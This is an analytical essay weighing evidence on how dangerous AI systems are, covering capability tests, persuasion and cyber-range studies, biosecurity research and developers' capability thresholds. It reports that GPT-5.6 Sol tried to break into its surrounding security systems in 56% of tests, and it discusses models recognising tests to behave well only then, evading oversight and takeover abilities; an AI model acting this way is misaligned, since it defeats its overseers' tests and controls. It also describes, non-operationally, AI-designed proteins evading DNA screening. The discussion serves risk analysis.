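Suppose testers think the probability that a model can do some dangerous task is p. Let m be the probability that a model with the ability would fail the test anyway, and assume that a model without the ability always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is:

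P(able, given failure) = pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)

If p is 50% and m is 40%, a failure lowers the probability only to 29%. If the testers work hard to get the model's best performance and reduce m to 5%, a failure lowers it to about 5%. The same result is therefore much stronger evidence after a serious attempt to make the model succeed. Further tests add less evidence if all the failures have one cause. For example, if a model fails ten tests because its software keeps cutting it off, those failures count as only one.

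The gpt-oss study had some of these problems. Most of the model's failures in cybersecurity came from managing time badly, using tools clumsily, abandoning promising approaches too early and similar mistakes. Better software might fix some of these, just as a change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The number of attempts matters too. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles with 367 tries at each.

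They did look for such gaps. In cybersecurity they tried several other ways of improving the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points. But they list further reasons why they may have underestimated the model, including small and incomplete training sets, simple tools and the possibility that an attacker could restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their tests also used harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and a substitute can be harder or easier than the real task.

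An argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability can also go out of date even if the developer doesn't change the model, because other people may build better tools for it or find better ways to train it. OpenAI can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach "High" capability if progress continued at a similar pace. If a model can do the dangerous tasks, its developer has to argue instead that it won't do them or that something else will stop it.

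## The abilities that make a superhuman system dangerous

A developer who argues that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe has to know which abilities a catastrophe would require. Bengio lists some of these abilities right after he defines "superdangerous": strategic reasoning, social persuasion and manipulation, research and development of new technologies, and coding and hacking. The list ends with "etc.", so he presumably didn't mean it to be complete.

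Two older lists include many of the same abilities. In his 2014 book, Bostrom described six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Bengio co-authored that paper, which appeared a month before the FAQ.

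| Ability | Bengio | Bostrom | Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Strategic reasoning | Strategizing | Political strategy; long-horizon planning |
| Influence over people | Social persuasion and manipulation | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception |
| New technology | Research and development | Technology research | Weapons acquisition |
| Computer attacks | Coding and hacking | Hacking | Cyber-offense |
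| Making money | Not listed | Economic productivity | Part of self-proliferation |
| Improving AI | Not listed | Intelligence amplification | AI development |
| Evading oversight | Not listed | A use of hacking and social manipulation | Situational awareness; self-proliferation |

All three lists include strategy, persuasion, technology and hacking. Bengio doesn't list making money, but elsewhere in the FAQ he imagines an AI paying people to act for it. He thinks organised criminals would probably do well-paid work without knowing the customer was an AI.

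Shevlane and colleagues add abilities that would help a system escape human control. For instance, a system's situational awareness includes the ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or used normally. This ability does no damage by itself, but a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, whether an AI has one of the superpowers depends on how capable the other agents around it are. An AI that hacks better than any human would lack the hacking superpower if its rivals had equally good AI systems. The summary adds that one strong skill might produce others, since an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills.

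### Why hacking counts and chess doesn't

The abilities on these lists give a system things that are useful for almost any purpose. Persuasion gives it influence over people. Hacking can give it money, computers and the power to disrupt services. Technology research can give it weapons. Strategic reasoning provides none of these directly, but it helps a system use its other abilities and what they provide more effectively.

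Chess skill, however superhuman, yields only won games and perhaps some prize money.

Translation is less clear-cut, because a system must write in 200 languages to persuade people in all of them. But competent translation would work nearly as well as superhuman translation. The same is true of many general skills, such as browsing the internet and understanding text. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately leave these skills off their list, even though a dangerous system would probably need them.

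We can test whether an ability belongs on the list by raising it from an ordinary to a superhuman level, keeping the rest of the system fixed, and asking how much the danger D increases. The increase is about zero for chess but may be large for hacking, depending on what else the system can do.

Suppose a plan requires breaking into a network, winning over an insider and building a device. If, for illustration, the system has a 10% chance of managing each, and the chances are independent, the plan has a 0.1% chance of working.

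| Abilities raised to a 90% chance of success | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Hacking | 0.9% |
| Hacking and persuasion | 8.1% |
| All three | 72.9% |

Superhuman hacking alone makes this plan nine times as likely to work, but the plan still nearly always fails. Shevlane and colleagues likewise expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities. They add that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing capability. If the system in the example is excellent at hacking and persuasion and hires someone with a 60% chance of building the device, the plan works 48.6% of the time.

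### Persuasion

A persuasive AI system could hold millions of conversations at once, perhaps enough to swing an election or turn part of a population against its government. It could also target a few people with unusual power or access, such as a minister, a bank employee or the engineers who supervise it. In the FAQ, Bengio describes a system that forms a manipulative emotional connection with people and gets them to do harmful things.

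*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of skilled human. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The team ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered its plans in advance.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Half the conversations lasted longer than 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. To allow for changes that would have happened anyway, they compared these participants with people who chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

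| Human persuaders | Number | Help and incentives | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | Three hours of practice; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; a week's notice of the issues; prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
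| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | Chose the issues; about eight hours of paid research; prizes of up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their old conversations had changed somebody's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. In an analysis that compared debaters with the AI used in the same experiment, the coaching reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

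Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed worked better. Debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI did no better or worse than the coached debaters.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in a short time. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

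In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. This suggests that AI persuasion can affect what people do as well as what they say they believe, at least when little is at stake.

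Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after their conversations, among those from the first three experiments who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

An effect of 1.9 points from one short conversation is still remarkable, and repeated conversations might sustain or increase it, though the experiments didn't test that. But persuading a population requires getting its attention, and most people won't spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with a stranger unless someone pays them. The experiments also used only text conversations with strangers, so a friend, a trusted doctor or a good salesperson speaking face to face might do better than the humans tested.

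The experiments strongly suggest that AI can beat experts at ordinary persuasion by text, but they provide much less evidence that it can manipulate a few powerful people or get someone to betray an employer or a country. Someone might move 13 points on a question of tax policy and still refuse to hand over a password, especially if they could lose their job for it.

### Hacking

To do serious damage, a hacker has to find a weakness in a system, use it to get in, extend their control to the machines that matter, and then steal, disrupt or destroy something. To threaten humanity, they would have to do this in many places, or in systems that a society can't do without, and cause damage faster than people could repair it.

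AISI measures the earlier stages with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

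A newer version of the same model did better a few weeks later, as did newer models on a harder range in December:

| Reported (2026) | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
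| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also estimates time horizons for hacking, similar to METR's for software but at 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 8 months, about a 2.8-fold increase per year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, nearly a sixfold increase per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The estimates are rough because AISI had only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and these models solved nearly all of them.

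The spring results came from small, weakly defended networks. Nobody was watching for intruders, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test range, partly answers that question. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two newest models found routes its designers had not planted. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used the range.

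The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to the fastest run. At $168 each, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, less than many companies pay a senior engineer.

But Zero Energy also had no human or AI team responding to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier starting point than intended. Like many simulated networks, this one was small and had no real users, and it lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. "Every completed run" excludes any runs that did not finish, so the success rate over all attempts may be lower.

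Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result is not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could get past a capable security team. He also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An attacker can cause widespread damage without beating the best defences if enough important organisations have poor ones.

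OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and developed working attacks from them. Astra also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

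There is now good evidence that the best models can carry out complete attacks on realistic networks without human help. It is much less clear what would happen if a model tried to disable a country's power supply while thousands of engineers, probably with AI systems of their own, were trying to stop it.

### Developing new technologies

To cause large-scale harm with a weapon, someone has to design it, build and test it, produce enough of it and deliver it. AI systems are strongest at the design stage, which mostly happens at a computer. The later stages need equipment, materials and practical skill.

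Researchers have studied this most carefully in biology, mainly because a virus could spread by itself once released. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The researchers asked 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to attempt five tasks with a harmless virus, which together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

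Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught them the procedures, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

| Result | With LLMs | Internet only |
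|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, although the second comes close. Participants with LLMs got further through the procedures, and for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a higher share of them completed the step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs could have done anything from lowering a novice's chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

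The figures of 5.2% and 6.6% don't show that the models were useless, because so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that if LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The figures are better evidence against a very large effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with LLMs and 12% without.

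Novices gained much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where they worked entirely on a computer. Access to LLMs raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a right answer. So a model can help a great deal with biology questions but much less in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons for the gap. Novices often can't tell when a model's answer is wrong, and the models frequently made mistakes when participants asked which pieces of DNA to use. Physical techniques may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM.

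The trial measured how much certain models helped certain people, which isn't the worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and someone with training would be better at using them and spotting their errors. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some tasks, so a real attempt would have been harder in those ways.

The novices in the trial were also trying to repeat known procedures, whereas the ability on Bengio's list is developing new technologies. The mathematical results of 2026 are closer to invention, and they suggest that AI can sometimes produce ideas that experts had missed. Unlike a proof, however, a new weapon or machine has to work outside the computer, so a system that could invent one might still need skilled people or very good robots to build it.

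### Strategic reasoning

Strategic reasoning means choosing actions based on how others will respond. A system with this ability could decide which computers are worth breaking into, whom to persuade first and when to keep quiet. It might also build a harmful plan out of actions that look harmless, such as renting servers under several names long before it needs them.

Shevlane and colleagues split this ability into two parts. Long-horizon planning means carrying out many connected steps and changing the plan when something unexpected happens. Political strategy means gaining and using influence among several parties with their own interests. They suggest that success in forecasting competitions about world affairs could be one sign of skill in political strategy.

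There is fairly good evidence of long-horizon planning in computer work. The time horizons METR measures have lengthened quickly, and the models that solved Zero Energy worked for many hours. Help Net Security reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. However, the network had no active defense against them.

A small amount of opposition can make a long plan much less likely to work. If each of 30 steps has a 97% chance of success, the whole plan works about 40% of the time. If an opponent reduces the chance at each step to 90%, the plan works only about 4% of the time. A system that is good at strategy would prepare alternatives, so this calculation underestimates its chances. The calculation still shows why a test without opponents reveals little about how a system would do against them.

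Cicero, a program that Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, had to negotiate in ordinary language with human opponents who could form alliances and break promises. In 2022, Meta reported that across 40 games in an online league, Cicero had scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. However, Meta had designed it for Diplomacy, which has seven players, fixed rules and a map that everyone can see.

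The Go program KataGo's losses to an amateur show why we shouldn't infer too much from a system's victories. An AI system pursuing a catastrophic goal might have a similar weakness. But a computer found KataGo's weakness by playing against it repeatedly, and people defending themselves against a real attack might have only one chance.

Strategic ability is hard to test well for the same reason. Nobody can run an election or a war a hundred times to see how often an AI's plan works, and a simulation is only as realistic as its designers can make it. Of the abilities on Bengio's list, this one has the weakest evidence, although it may matter most to a system that has to overcome organised resistance.

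### Developers' capability thresholds

AI companies have turned parts of these lists into rules. The rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company requires stronger protections before it develops a model further or releases it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two such levels, High and Critical, separately for each domain.

| Domain and level | What the model can do |
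|---|---|
| Biology, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat |
| Cybersecurity, High | Develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal alone |

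The definition of High in cybersecurity comes from an OpenAI post about preparing for models at that level. OpenAI first treated a model as High in that domain in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

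Like "superdangerous", these thresholds depend on what a model could do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". This is close to Bengio's definition, except that it doesn't require the model to be superhuman.

Astra is in a more dangerous category than GPT-5.6 Sol because it is better at hacking, even though its propensities were safer in tests. OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks in which they could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. In one set of these tests, Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in 56% of the time, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared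 with 59% for Sol.

OpenAI requires protections against both misuse and loss of control. These are meant to stop malicious people from using Astra for attacks, and to detect and stop Astra if it takes harmful actions that nobody asked for.

No threshold requires breadth. A model that excelled only at hacking could be Critical in cybersecurity, though it would be too narrow to be superdangerous. Leaving breadth out is surely the better approach for a company deciding how carefully to guard a model, since the number of unrelated tasks the model can do has little bearing on whether to restrict its ability to attack hospitals.

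Astra may well be superhuman under Bengio's loose wording, but also being Critical under OpenAI's framework doesn't make it superdangerous. The framework is about severe harm, which a model could cause while being far from a threat to humanity.

The thresholds also describe a model's ability without its safeguards. OpenAI released Astra because it believed that refusals, monitoring and restricted access had reduced the risk enough. Safeguards that an attacker can't remove lower the danger D, but they don't change the model's level in the framework. If somebody stole the model and ran it without them, D would rise.

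A set of thresholds can also leave out a dangerous ability. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks and chose to address it through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. A model could therefore become more persuasive than any human without crossing any of the framework's thresholds. Persuasion is harder to fit into such a framework than hacking, because charities, teachers and con artists all use it, and it is hard to say at what point it becomes severe harm.

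## Danger from specialised systems in human hands

Bengio argues that an AI system could have a catastrophic impact without being better than people at everything. He gives the example of a virus, which could destroy humanity with virtually no intelligence.

A pathogen can do enormous harm without being intelligent. Smallpox helped bring down the Aztec civilisation, and the Black Death caused populations to collapse across Europe. A virus doesn't need to contain much information either. The virus that causes covid-19 killed 4 million people in 18 months, and *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) prints its genome on one page as a single number.

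But a virus gets its power from copying itself inside our bodies, which software can't do. A pocket calculator is arguably more intelligent than a virus, yet it is harmless. The virus example therefore doesn't prove that an AI system with little intelligence, or with intelligence in only one field, would be dangerous. It also doesn't prove that a virus could kill everyone, since the worst plagues in history left survivors.

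Viruses are more relevant to AI as something that a specialised system might help people make. This suggests an argument that a threat doesn't require generality:

1. Some catastrophes require exceptional ability in only one or a few domains.
2. A specialised AI system can supply that ability.
3. A person can supply the goal and the remaining skills.
4. Therefore, a specialised system can be what makes a catastrophe possible.

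### People working with "savants"

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, makes an argument of this kind. He calls a computing system a savant if it greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains. His examples range from a pocket calculator to a program that predicts how proteins fold.

He also separates a central system, which decides what to do, from the peripheral systems through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories and even words. Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus enabled him to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938, which he could not have done in Switzerland. An asteroid has no central system but could still end civilisation.

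In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes a superintelligence that designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that malicious people could produce such a microbe sooner, because they already exist, have their own staff and laboratories, and would need only specialised software to help with the design. His argument draws on something close to the distinction between intelligence and affordances.

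The design of a biological weapon can be described as a search problem. The number of possible genomes is astronomical and hardly any would suit an attacker, so our main protection is the difficulty of finding one that would. Software that narrows the search weakens this protection, even if it can do nothing else.

Sotos adds that such software must exist before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel in every domain, including biology. This doesn't quite follow, since a single system could become excellent at biology and everything else at about the same time. But specialised programs have usually come first, as they did in chess, Go and predicting protein structures.

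### The median lifetime of a civilisation

To compare the two dangers, Sotos supposes that N people or machines are each able to end civilisation, by which he means a profound loss of technological capacity or the extinction of humanity. They act independently, and each has the same probability P of doing it in any given year. The probability that civilisation survives for y years is then:

(1 − P)^(Ny)

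Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median lifetime:

Median lifetime = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P))

Suppose 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year. Civilisation's median lifetime would then be 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same annual chance would shorten it by 28 days.

| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime | Loss from adding one more |
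|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days |
| 30,000 | 23 years | Under 7 hours |
| 180,000 | 3.85 years | About 11 minutes |

The loss shrinks roughly with the square of N, the number of biologists, so if there are ten times as many biologists, the newcomer causes about a hundredth of the loss. The figure of 180,000 is the number of people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Sotos concludes that the first superintelligence might matter no more to our survival than one more molecular biologist.

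### Adding a much more dangerous actor

That conclusion assumes that the superintelligence is about as likely to end civilisation as each biologist. Sotos knows this, and he also considers a machine with a 5% chance per year, which he treats as equivalent to 50,000 more biologists. His formula is easy to extend to this case:

Median lifetime = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P) + ln(1 − 0.05))

| People able to end civilisation | Median without the machine | Median with the machine |
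|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 12.8 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.85 years | 3.0 years |

In a world with 3,000 capable biologists, the machine shortens the median lifetime from 231 years to 12.8. Removing all the biologists but keeping the machine would extend it only to 13.5 years. The same formula can therefore make superintelligence look either trivial or overwhelmingly important.

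Sotos replies that 50,000 people with the power to end civilisation are a nearer and more probable danger than software whose goal is to kill everyone. He adds that there is a ceiling effect, because if people already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence with that goal could add at most one percentage point to the risk.

Both replies depend on the existing risk being very high, and the evidence for that is thin. Sotos infers that some people can already engineer a pandemic virus. He bases this partly on the debate over the origin of covid-19, in which he saw nobody claim that scientists in 2019 lacked the skill to make the virus. But covid-19 did not end civilisation, and someone who could make a virus like it might be unable to make one that would. He admits that his numbers in this part of the paper are speculative.

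We have also survived since he wrote, but this is only mild evidence against his highest estimate, because with 180,000 capable people the chance of surviving five years would be about 41%. With 3,000 it would be 98.5%, so our survival is almost no evidence either way.

His formula is more useful for thinking about specialised systems than for dismissing superintelligence. A program that designs genomes doesn't count as one of the N, because it doesn't decide to do anything, but it could increase N by giving more people a difficult ability. If it raised N from 3,000 to 30,000, the median lifetime would fall from 231 years to 23, even if no machine had a goal of its own.

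The newcomers might also differ from the experts in P. An expert has spent years in training, among colleagues who might notice something alarming. Someone who can skip those years may be more impulsive and have less to lose. They may also be less competent, and so less likely to succeed.

### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

The formula assumes that specialised software can supply a missing ability. In a well-known experiment published in 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a model that normally designs medicines and changed its objective to favour molecules it predicted to be toxic. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review of computational drug design, the model produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules it predicted to be even more toxic.

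The model was still the same kind of tool, and its ability to predict what harms the body was as useful for finding poisons as for avoiding them. People may therefore be able to reverse a specialised system's goal quite easily while keeping its abilities. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the paper as a "wake-up call" for people using AI to discover drugs. Urbina and colleagues later briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

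However, nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the experiment did not show that the new ones were as toxic as predicted. It also did not cover producing a chemical or using it against people.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objects that we already have enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. I think he has a good point. An attacker who can't make or deliver a known poison gains little from a list of 10,000 unknown ones. A poison also doesn't multiply, so killing a large fraction of humanity with one would take an enormous quantity. The experiment is good evidence that specialised systems are easy to redirect, but weak evidence that this one could threaten humanity.

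### Models that design genomes

Biology is more worrying because a virus can spread by itself. Genome language models learn patterns from DNA roughly as chatbots learn them from text, and they can generate new sequences. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, Merchant, King and colleagues (2025) used a model called Evo to design new genes and tested their activity in the laboratory.

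Designing a whole genome is harder because its genes have to work together. King, Driscoll and colleagues, in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, report the first complete genomes that such models have designed for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The paper appeared in *Science* in August 2026. The researchers used a small, well-studied virus that infects *E. coli* as their template. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (2026) gives the numbers:

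| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Designs the models generated | About 700,000 |
| Designs the researchers chose to build | 285 |
| Viruses that worked | 16 |

Some of the 16 attacked the bacteria more effectively than the original virus did. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports that combinations of them overcame two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to viruses like the original. A comparable mixture of natural viruses could not do this, according to CAS, a chemical information service. Such combinations could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

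The work supports the second premise better than the chemistry experiment does, because the designs became working viruses. The models also have no broad understanding of the world and couldn't plan a journey or hold a conversation, but they helped produce something that the researchers say had been largely beyond reach.

Even so, Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* is right that the study doesn't show that AI can design a pandemic virus. The viruses in the study infect bacteria, not people. About 94% of the designs the researchers built didn't work, even though they had built only the most promising ones. CAS adds that as genomes get longer, the number of designs to build and test rises much faster than the computation needed to generate them.

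In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) cite separate findings that the working designs stay close to known viruses and that the models' longer sequences lack some features of natural genomes. They also distinguish making a working organism from making a dangerous one. To threaten many people, a virus would have to infect humans, spread between them and cause severe disease, among other things, and a new sequence might do none of these.

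In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that some models could already generate designs for new pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. As of September, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed by experiment that it worked. Both claims can be true because a design made on a computer may fail in the laboratory.

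The developers left viruses that infect humans out of the genome models' training data as a precaution. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers partly undid this exclusion with further training, although the altered model gained only modest ability. It is also unclear whether a model needs data on a dangerous virus to produce something like it. Scientific American points out that if a model could do so after training on a general collection of viral genomes, that would be harder to prevent.

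### Screening orders for DNA

A genome on a computer is only text until someone makes the molecule it describes. Most people who need DNA order it from a company, and many companies compare orders with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. A specialised system could weaken this defence by designing a protein that does the same thing as a dangerous one but has a different sequence.

Bruce Wittmann and colleagues had earlier found that AI-designed proteins could get past biosecurity screening software, and the developers then updated it. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four of the updated programs on short fragments from 5,505 sequences, including AI redesigns and the natural proteins they were based on. They also used harmless sequences to check for false alarms.

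Two programs did well without further changes, even on fragments of the shortest length that US guidance recommends companies detect from October 2026. One other program missed too many dangerous fragments and another flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. On a scale where 1 means every verdict is right and −1 means every verdict is wrong, the four scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8 on the short fragments.

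Wittmann and colleagues also cite a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggested that current design tools may not be able to make proteins that still work and are different enough to escape the updated software. Together, these results are fairly reassuring about today's tools.

They are less reassuring about the future, because all four programs detect a fragment less often the less it resembles the natural protein. The programs would fail if design models became able to make working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening may keep pandemic viruses out of most people's hands for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it.

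One alternative is to predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because working proteins must obey physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn. It proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues report that no such system is ready for use, and they don't know whether a short fragment alone would contain enough information.

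Defenders can use specialised systems too. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that could help detect biological agents, and others that bind to influenza or covid-19 viruses and might become treatments. Sotos expects attackers to keep the advantage, because a microbe can spread before a countermeasure exists and because defenders have to prepare for every attack when only one has to succeed.

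### "A design is not a weapon"

As sceptics may point out, none of these systems has made a weapon on its own, and Sotos's distinction between central and peripheral systems implies the same. A model that prints a sequence hasn't built a virus, grown it or released it. But the argument is about a person using a model, so the danger depends on whether the design was what that person lacked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state laboratory with a good weapon design has a 50% chance of making and using the weapon, and that a lone amateur with such a design has a 0.1% chance. A new tool raises each one's chance of getting the design from 2% to 40%.

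| | Success without the tool | Success with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | 1% | 20% |
| Lone amateur | 0.002% | 0.04% |

The tool makes both the laboratory and the amateur 20 times as likely to succeed, but the laboratory's chance rises by 19 percentage points and the amateur's by less than 0.05. The objection is therefore strong for an amateur and much weaker for someone with skilled staff and equipment. If the laboratory already had a perfectly good design, the tool would not help it.

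In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, general-purpose models gave novices no significant advantage on the core tasks. Chan and colleagues think that lone actors mainly gain information and help solving problems, while organised groups can turn information into action by pooling skills and equipment. States may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. An insider at a legitimate laboratory is a separate problem because they may already have permission to use the materials.

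The total risk also depends on how many people in each group would try. States have few reasons to release something that could kill their own citizens, although several have run biological weapons programmes. Very few individuals want to cause a catastrophe, but there are billions of people. Bengio argues in the FAQ that a few people with violent or misguided intentions are enough if they can access a very dangerous technology.

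He thinks software differs from nuclear weapons most in how easily people can get access to it. Nuclear material is hard to obtain and few people can operate the weapons, but anyone can download a program. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Of the tools it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers don't seem to restrict the more dangerous tools more tightly.

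Using such a tool well still takes expertise. Developers are adding chat interfaces that let people operate biological software in ordinary language, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the interfaces' effect on overall risk is unclear, especially for novices.

The third premise is therefore true of only a minority of people. A skilled group could plausibly supply everything except the design, but a typical malicious individual would lack many other things too.

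### Why Bengio calls specialised systems safer

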